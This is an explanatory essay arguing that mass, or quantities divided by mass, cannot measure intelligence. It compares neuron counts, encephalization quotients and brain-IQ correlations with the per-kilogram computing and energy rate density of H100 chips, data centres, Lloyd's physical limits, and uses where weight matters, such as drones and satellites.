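The elephant's cerebellum holds 97.5% of the neurons in its brain. Each gram of cerebellum has 214 million neurons, compared with 2 million in a gram of cortex. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest, though they did not test the idea, that the extra neurons control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction.

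The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a person's but has a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex is the simplest explanation for human abilities. They estimate that chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have 8 to 9 billion cortical neurons, which places the elephant between monkeys and great apes. This ranking fits elephants' behaviour fairly well, since they cooperate and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

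The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The elephant figures come from doubling the counts for half of one adult male's brain. Counts for people also vary a lot. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies whose averages for the cortex were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Even the lowest average is nearly twice the count from that elephant, but an older estimate for elephants was 7 to 8 billion, which overlaps with the lowest counts for individual people.

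Whales are harder to rank by neuron count. Herculano-Houzel predicted that a 3.65-kilogram whale brain would hold about 21 billion neurons in total if whales followed the rodent rule. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex alone, more than twice Herculano-Houzel's figure for people. Mortensen's team counted cells in slices, so the two numbers aren't fully comparable, but the difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anyone who ranks the intelligence of species by cortical neurons has to explain why the pilot whale isn't the most intelligent, or accept that its intelligence is hard for us to recognise.

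### Brain size relative to the body

Long before anyone could count neurons reliably, researchers tried to rescue brain size by allowing for the size of the body. Large animals have large brains partly because they have more muscle and skin to manage. In 1973, Harry Jerison proposed the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for a mammal of its weight. With both masses in grams, his formula is:

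EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams, so a 1,400-gram brain gives an EQ of 7.2. A 5-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3,500 grams and an EQ of 1.3. Whales and dolphins reach about 3. No other species comes close to people, which helps explain why the measure became popular.

EQ does worse at ranking the other animals. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, but gorillas do better on tests of cognition. The elephant's EQ is about the same as that of a camel or a squirrel. Published EQs also depend on which animals researchers use to calculate expected brain mass. *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, gives elephants an EQ of about 2.0 instead of 1.3.

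One problem with EQ is that it can change when the brain doesn't. If a species doubled its body mass and kept the same brain, its EQ would fall by 37%. Herculano-Houzel thinks something like this happened to the great apes, whose bodies grew much larger while their brains did not. On this view, the human brain looks more exceptional than it is because gorillas have unusually large bodies. She also suggests that an ape can't find enough food each day to support both a very large body and very many neurons.

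### Where size does predict ability

Brain size is a better guide to intelligence within one group of animals than across groups. A 2007 comparison of non-human primates found that total brain size predicted cognitive ability better than EQ did. This makes sense if primate brains gain neurons in proportion to their mass, because a heavier primate brain then has more neurons.

Birds show a similar pattern. Kabadayi and colleagues combined their crows with seven other species of bird and found that species with larger brains scored higher on the tube task. Absolute brain size fitted the scores better than brain size relative to the body. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which birds with larger brains, and those with more neurons in the forebrain, were more likely to invent new behaviour, such as ways of feeding. A jackdaw can still outscore a gorilla, whose brain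 has 94 times the volume, so a trend within birds can't be extended to apes.

Even within a single group of animals, a larger cortex doesn't always have more neurons. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles* reports that a brown bear's cortex is about ten times as large as a cat's, but both have some 250 million neurons. A golden retriever has 623 million. Herculano-Houzel suspects that a large predator can't catch enough food to support more neurons.

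### Brain volume and test scores in people

People with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the correlation is weak. The largest meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, covers 86 studies and more than 26,000 people. In this study, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) pooled the data in many ways and found that most reasonable choices gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that is associated with brain volume, about 6%.

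The UK Biobank, a large health study, provides a check from a single sample, which avoids combining studies that used different scanners and tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives a correlation of 0.276 between brain size and intelligence among 18,426 people aged 44 to 81, so brain size accounts for 7.6% of the variation in intelligence. Not everyone took every test, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports that about 7,300 to 8,200 people completed the full set.

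The measured correlation between brain size and intelligence may be higher with better intelligence tests. One reanalysis of an earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.31 in healthy adults, and 0.39 in the studies with the best tests. Even a correlation of 0.39 would leave about 85% of the variation in intelligence unexplained.

If the correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.276, someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly a tenth) larger than average would be expected to score about 4 IQ points above average. The scores of people with the same brain size would still vary almost as much as those of people in general, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points instead of 15. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 59% of the time.

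The correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores doesn't show that extra volume causes higher scores, since genes or childhood health could affect both. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, but the two groups' average scores differ very little or not at all, so a difference in average brain volume doesn't imply that two groups differ in ability.

### Sutskever's plot of brains and bodies

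Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used brain mass to make an argument about AI at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024. For years, companies had improved language models by training larger networks on more text. Sutskever said this approach would end because "we have but one internet" and the supply of text was not growing. He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass for mammals on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line.

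When brain mass is plotted against body mass, most mammals lie near one line, but hominids, which include humans and their extinct relatives, lie along a steeper one, meaning their brain mass rises faster with body mass. In the transcript quoted in *Pre-Training Is Dead*, Sutskever called this a "precedent", an example of biology finding a different kind of scaling. *An observation on self-play*, a forum post about the talk, interprets this to mean that AI has several scaling laws, of which researchers have identified only the first.

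The graph supports the modest claim that a trend which holds across many species can change in one of them, which is relevant to anyone who expects a trend in AI to continue or to stop. But the graph doesn't show what would replace training on more text. Its horizontal axis is body mass, which has no obvious counterpart in AI, and its vertical axis is brain mass rather than ability.

Herculano-Houzel's counts show that human brains follow the same rule for neurons as other primate brains. The steeper line may therefore mean only that our ancestors added more of the same kind of tissue without growing much larger bodies, which would be closer to ordinary scaling than to a new kind. But Castrillon and colleagues found that signalling uses up to 67% more energy in the brain regions that expanded most in human evolution than in regions for sensing and movement, which suggests that the way the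 tissue works also changed.

The difference between rodents and primates would have been a better example for Sutskever. For the same tenfold increase in neurons, a primate brain grows about a third as much as a rodent's, so a change in design let brains gain neurons with less growth in size. As he predicted, AI companies have since found another way to improve results, using language models that reason at length before answering, but the graph could not have shown which method would work.

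## Computing per kilogram

Computing per kilogram depends on which mass is counted, and for a modern AI chip that choice can change the result nearly a millionfold. This makes it an unreliable way to correct for size, which the encephalization quotient was meant to do because brain mass alone ranks animals badly.

### Weighing one accelerator

The die of Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a thickness of about 0.775 millimetres. At silicon's density of 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, it weighs about 1.5 grams. Nvidia rates the chip at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

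990 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 0.00147 kg ≈ 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s per kilogram

A bare die can't do anything on its own, and the module that includes its memory stacks, circuit board and heat sink weighs roughly 2 kilograms. Nvidia's eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, or 16 per chip, and a rack of four servers weighs around 750 kilograms with its cabinet, switches and cables. Buildings vary too much for a standard figure. If a data centre with 16,000 H100s weighed 16,000 tonnes, including its generators, transformers and cooling plant, that would be one tonne per chip, though the true figure could easily be half or double. If the electricity came from coal, each chip would also need about 6 tonnes of coal a year.

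The mass counted for the brain also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, estimates that people eat about 3% of their body mass a day, or roughly 700 kilograms a year for a 65-kilogram adult. The table puts the brain's throughput at 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match the brain.

| What the mass includes | Mass | FLOP/s per kilogram |
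|---|---|---|
| H100 die | 1.5 g | 7 × 10^17 |
| Module with memory and heat sink | 2 kg | 5 × 10^14 |
| Chip's share of its server | 16 kg | 6 × 10^13 |
| Chip's share of its rack | 23 kg | 4 × 10^13 |
| Chip's share of the data centre | 1 tonne | 10^12 |
| Data centre and a year's coal | 7 tonnes | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Brain | 1.4 kg | 7 × 10^14 |
| Whole body | 65 kg | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Body and a year's food | 775 kg | 1.3 × 10^12 |

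The H100's computing per kilogram falls by a factor of almost 700,000 from the die to the data centre. The brain's falls about 550-fold from the organ alone to the body with its food. Carlsmith's range for the brain, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans a factor of 10,000, so what is counted as part of the machine affects the comparison more than the uncertainty about how much the brain computes.

The H100's rated computing speed and the brain's estimated speed happen to be almost equal, so comparing their computing per kilogram amounts to comparing weights. Counting only the die's weight, the chip does about 940 times as much computing per kilogram as the brain. Counting the data centre's weight, it does about 1/700 as much. If the brain's side also includes the rest of the person and a year's food, the data centre and the person are nearly equal.

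Measuring memory instead of speed changes the result again. Cannell's figure of 125 terabytes for the brain works out to about 90 terabytes per kilogram. Holding that much in H100s would take about 1,600 of them, in servers weighing 26 tonnes. A one-terabyte microSD card can't compute, but it weighs about a quarter of a gram, so 125 cards would hold the same amount and weigh 31 grams. Per kilogram, the cards store about 45 times as much as a brain.

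### Chaisson's energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed a measure called energy rate density, the energy that passes through a system per second per gram. He gives the energy in ergs (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule), so one watt per kilogram is 10,000 erg per second per gram. A 1,350-gram brain that uses 20 watts has an energy rate density of about 150,000 erg per second per gram.

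Chaisson uses the measure to compare the complexity of systems from galaxies to aircraft. Stars, animals and societies all need a flow of energy to keep their structure, and he argues that more complex systems need a larger flow per gram. His values rise in the order he expects, from about 0.1 for the Milky Way to 2 for the Sun, 20,000 for the human body and 500,000 for modern society.

The same calculation for the H100 depends on which parts' power is counted. The die weighs 1.5 grams and the chip draws 700 watts, which gives 4.8 billion erg per second per gram. Some of that power goes to the memory beside the die, and excluding that share lowers the figure to about 4 billion.

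| System | Erg per second per gram | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H100 die | 4.8 × 10^9 | Rated power, including memory |
| F-35 fighter jet | 8 × 10^7 | Chaisson |
| *Azotobacter*, a soil bacterium | 10^7 | Chaisson's 2001 book |
| H100 module | 3.5 × 10^6 | Rated power |
| Car | 10^6 | Chaisson |
| H100 rack | 5 × 10^5 | Four servers at 10.2 kW each |
| All human society | 5 × 10^5 | Chaisson |
| Human brain | 1.5 × 10^5 | Chaisson |
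| Human body | 2 × 10^4 | Chaisson |
| H100 data centre | 1.5 × 10^4 | 23 MW and 16,000 tonnes |
| Average plant | 900 | Chaisson's 2001 book |

If the measure tracked complexity, the die would be about 30,000 times as complex as a human brain, a rack full of such dies would be only 3.6 times as complex, and the data centre around the racks would be simpler than a human body. It would be odd for a system to become simpler as working parts are added. *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (Solis, 2023) raises the same objection about galaxies, which have a lower value than the Sun although they contain billions of stars.

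Some of the rankings among living things are just as strange. Chaisson estimates that the heart uses 15 watts. Since it weighs about 300 grams, its value is about 500,000, more than three times the brain's. The kidneys also score higher than the brain. A mouse's brain, at about 100,000, is close to a human's, and Chaisson notes that an infant's brain scores several times higher than an adult's. He accepts that the heart and the gut may be about as complex as the brain, since a person can't live without them. That may be a defensible view of complexity, but it means the number can't be used as a measure of thought.

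### How Chaisson treats computers

Chaisson's 2001 book, *Cosmic Evolution*, discussed the Pentium II, a late-1990s processor. Science Musings (2000), a column about the book, gives the processor's energy rate density as over 10 billion, and Solis gives it as 10^11. Chaisson concluded that such chips were more complex than human brains because they calculate faster, though they were not more sentient. Robert Pepperell, who reviewed the book in 2001, called this conclusion "rather unconvincing" and said it ignored the difference between a linear processor and a massively parallel organ.

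Chaisson's figure for the Pentium II is also hard to reproduce. The chip drew roughly 30 to 40 watts and its die weighed 0.2 to 0.3 grams, which gives about 1.3 billion ergs per second per gram. His value is 10 to 100 times higher, probably because he counted only a thin layer of the silicon. At 10^11, a Pentium II would by his measure be about 20 times as complex as an H100, which does more than two million times as many operations a second.

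Thirteen years later, Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, made the comparison with whole computers instead of chips, and the gap with the brain almost disappeared. He put ENIAC, the room-sized computer of the 1940s, at 64,000, the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s at 320,000, a 1990 desktop at 200,000 and a MacBook laptop at 280,000. These values differ by a factor of five at most, while computing speed rose many millionfold over the same period. The Cray-1 also has a higher value than the much faster MacBook.

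Disagreements about the inputs can reorder the list. Chaisson assumed that ENIAC drew 50 kilowatts, but New Space Economy's *The long tug of war between computing power and energy* (2026) gives about 150 kilowatts. At 150 kilowatts and Chaisson's weight of 8.5 tons, ENIAC would score 195,000, above the human brain. But most histories put its weight closer to 27 tonnes, which would lower the score to about 56,000.

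For the iPhone 4, Chaisson used the power it draws while charging, about 4 watts, and got a value of 300,000. The phone's battery held about 5 watt-hours, so a user who emptied it once a day would use an average of 0.2 watts, which would give a value of about 17,000. By his measure, the phone would therefore be eighteen times as complex while charging as it is in average daily use.

For society, Chaisson divides humanity's 19 trillion watts by the mass of people alone. He leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles, just as he leaves out clothes when he weighs a body. Including the roughly one trillion tonnes of things people have built would cut society's value from 500,000 to about 190, less than an average plant's. His rule is reasonable for ant colonies, where the dirt isn't part of the colony, but it works less well for an industrial society, where the buildings and machines he leaves out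 use most of the energy.

The measure also gives wasteful systems higher values. As Solis points out, Chaisson counts all the energy that flows through a system, including what it loses as heat, so a more efficient system appears less complex. When Nvidia raised Rubin's power rating, the processor's energy rate density rose by 28% without any change to its transistors. A redesign that did the same work on half the power would halve the value. Solis adds that Chaisson never checks his values against an independent measure of complexity, which makes the argument circular.

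Chaisson defends the measure by saying that he is looking for broad trends and expects outliers, and the trend from stars to animals to machines does hold over many orders of magnitude. He calls energy rate density "a proposed measure of complexity, not necessarily of intelligence", and says that a higher value does not make a machine smarter than a person. Using it to compare the intelligence of brains and chips therefore goes beyond his claim.

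### Bremermann's limit and the ultimate laptop

Physics sets a maximum on computation per kilogram. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed that no system, living or artificial, could process more than about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. The modern form of his limit is a kilogram's total energy, mc², divided by Planck's constant, which is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second.

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, reached a similar number by a sounder route. He notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd started instead from a theorem of quantum mechanics, which shows that a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that can be told apart from it:

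minimum time per operation = πħ ÷ 2E

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Inverting the formula gives the maximum number of operations per second, 2E/πħ. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, so its limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, exactly four times the modern form of Bremermann's figure. The total is the same whether the energy is split among many slow parts or concentrated in a few fast ones. Lloyd called a one-kilogram, one-litre machine working at this limit the "ultimate laptop".

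To reach the limit, the laptop would have to convert all its matter into energy. Its memory would then be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also make errors and have to get rid of them as heat. Even with fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's power output.

Lloyd also considered a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter. If every atomic nucleus stored a bit, and each bit took part in 10^15 operations a second, the computer would perform about 10^40 operations a second. Nobody knows how to control matter that precisely in bulk, and getting data in and out would be another obstacle. At a trillion bits a second, reading 10^23 bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years. Real computers use huge numbers of electrons for each bit because that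 makes them reliable and possible to manufacture.

Per kilogram, an H100 die performs about 10^29 times fewer operations a second than the ultimate laptop, even if each FLOP counts as thousands of elementary operations. This gap is no use to engineers, because other limits, including heat, apply long before Lloyd's limit. By Lloyd's formula, one joule is enough for 6 × 10^33 operations a second. But Landauer's limit allows a conventional 20-watt computer at body temperature only 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, about twelve orders of magnitude fewer.

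The limit also depends only on how much energy the matter contains, so a brain, a computer and a bag of sugar of equal mass all have the same maximum. It therefore doesn't show whether an object can solve problems.

### Why mass can't measure intelligence

The case against using mass, or anything divided by mass, as a measure of intelligence has four premises:

1. The mass of a computing system depends on where someone draws its boundary and on the technology used to build it.
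2. Equal masses of silicon from different years differ enormously in how much they compute.
3. The same hardware can be more or less capable depending on its software and training, while its mass stays the same.
4. Most of the mass in these systems does no computing.

A measure of intelligence should change when, and only when, intelligence changes. Mass does not meet this standard, because a steel cabinet can make a computer much heavier without making it smarter, and better software can make it much smarter without adding weight.

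Computing per kilogram has also risen over time. A Pentium II could do at most about 450 million floating-point operations a second, or 2.4 trillion per second for each kilogram of its die. An H100 die does about 10,000 times as much per kilogram with 64-bit numbers and about 280,000 times as much with 16-bit numbers, though both dies are made of nearly the same material.

Grace estimated in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (2016) that the world's computing hardware could perform at least 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. About 200,000 H100s can now reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, in servers weighing about 3,300 tonnes in total. Matching it in 32-bit arithmetic would take about 3 million H100s, in servers weighing about 49,000 tonnes. Both weights are far less than that of the world's computers in 2016, which included more than a billion PCs.

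Grace's essay also shows how much depends on software. She wanted to know how many human minds the world's hardware could run, but nobody then knew how to build general AI, so she couldn't say how efficiently hardware could run it. She used the brain's computing rate as a stand-in. Published estimates of that rate ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, so the world's hardware was equivalent to anywhere from a few million brains to less than one, and to about 200 at the median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s.

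Sharma made a similar conversion for 2024 and found that the AI hardware in the world's data centres was equivalent to between 10^5 and 10^7 brains. He warns that these figures are upper limits on physical capacity, not counts of minds. Without suitable software, the hardware would run no minds, whatever its weight.

Training also changes what a machine can do without making it larger or heavier. Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers and its output is gibberish. After training, it may write working programs. Both versions take up the same amount of memory, need the same chips, and use about the same energy per token. People's brains also don't get noticeably heavier when they learn. Five years of learning Mandarin, for example, changes the strengths and connections of some synapses.

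Most of the mass of digital hardware does no computing. An H100's transistors lie within roughly the top tenth of a micrometre of the die, which is more than 7,000 times as thick as that layer. The layer weighs about 0.2 milligrams, or one part in 86 million of the chip's share of its server's mass. The rest conducts heat, carries current, holds things in place or stores data.

The premise that much of the mass is idle is more doubtful for brains. About 80% of a living brain is water, but neurons signal by moving ions through that water, so the water is hard to call idle. Chirimuuta, who thinks the chemistry of living cells is part of the computation, would reject the premise entirely. Either way, the effects of software and training are enough to show that mass can't measure intelligence.

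### More hardware and better models

AI companies have built more capable models by buying more hardware, which is heavy, so someone could still object to this argument. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training computation grows, by about a tenth for each tenfold increase. Companies acted on this finding. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

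But the curve relates error to the number of operations, which is a machine's speed multiplied by its running time, so a given number of operations doesn't require a given mass. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 days on roughly 16,000 H100s, whose servers would weigh around 260 tonnes. Meta could have done the same training with half as many chips, and so about 130 tonnes of servers, by running them for twice as long. The finished model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it would fit on a one-terabyte microSD card.

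In practice companies don't wait, because rivals would release better models first and chips go out of date. So at any one time, the company with the heaviest cluster can usually train the largest model. Within one generation of hardware, weight roughly tracks computation, much as brain mass roughly tracks neuron number among primates. Weight is a poor guide across generations because newer chips do more computation per gram.

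It also fails when researchers find better methods. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, after three years a company could reach the same performance with about a twenty-third of the chips, even if the chips hadn't improved.

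In 2022, for example, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that its model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, did better on most tests than its earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion. Chinchilla also needed a quarter of the memory to run. DeepMind had trained it on more than four times as much text, using about the same total computation.

Better methods depend partly on hardware, since researchers find many of them by running experiments on large clusters. A laboratory with few chips would probably make slower progress. Computation is therefore an important cause of capability in AI, both directly and through research, but that is no reason to compare machines by weight.

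### Where weight matters

Weight does matter to anyone who has to carry, lift or launch a computer. The relevant figure is then the total weight of a device that can do the job, including its battery and cooling.

A lithium-ion battery stores about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so a portable device needs about 4 grams of battery for each watt-hour of computing. The median Gemini prompt, at 0.24 watt-hours, would need about a gram. A coding-agent task that uses 150 watt-hours would need 600 grams, three times the weight of a typical phone. This is one reason phones send hard requests to a data centre.

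A robot's computer drawing 20 kilowatts, a thousand times a brain's power, would drain 80 kilograms of batteries every hour. A humanoid robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run that computer for only six minutes, even if its motors used no power.

Animals store energy in body fat, which holds about 9,000 watt-hours per kilogram, 36 times as much as a battery. The 480 watt-hours a brain uses each day equal the energy in 53 grams of fat or 1.9 kilograms of battery.

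A drone can use more power to carry its computer than to run it. Suppose a one-kilogram drone needs 150 watts to hover and its battery lasts 30 minutes. With the same propellers, the power needed to hover is proportional to the drone's weight raised to the exponent 1.5. Adding a 200-gram computer that draws 15 watts raises the hovering power by about 47 watts, about three times what the computer itself draws. The drone now needs 212 watts and can fly for 21 minutes.

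The same trade-off applies to birds. Chaisson estimates that a murre, a seabird, uses about 10^6 erg per second per gram in flight, or 100 watts per kilogram. Brain tissue uses 10 to 15 watts per kilogram, so a flying murre needs roughly seven to ten times as much power to carry a gram of brain as to run it. This may help explain why parrots and songbirds pack so many small neurons into each gram, though other explanations are possible.

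Launching a satellite costs a few thousand dollars per kilogram, which limits its weight. At $3,000 per kilogram, launching a 130-kilogram server would cost $390,000, more than the $240,000 price of its eight H100s. The server would also need solar panels for power, and radiators because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre, so each 700-watt H100 would need about a square metre of radiator, and more if sunlight fell on it.

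Weight limits a brain in a skull too. The brain floats in cerebrospinal fluid, which reduces its effective weight from 1,400 grams to about 50 and keeps it from being crushed against the bone. But the neck still has to hold up the whole head, which weighs around 5 kilograms. A single H100's share of its server weighs three times as much as a head.
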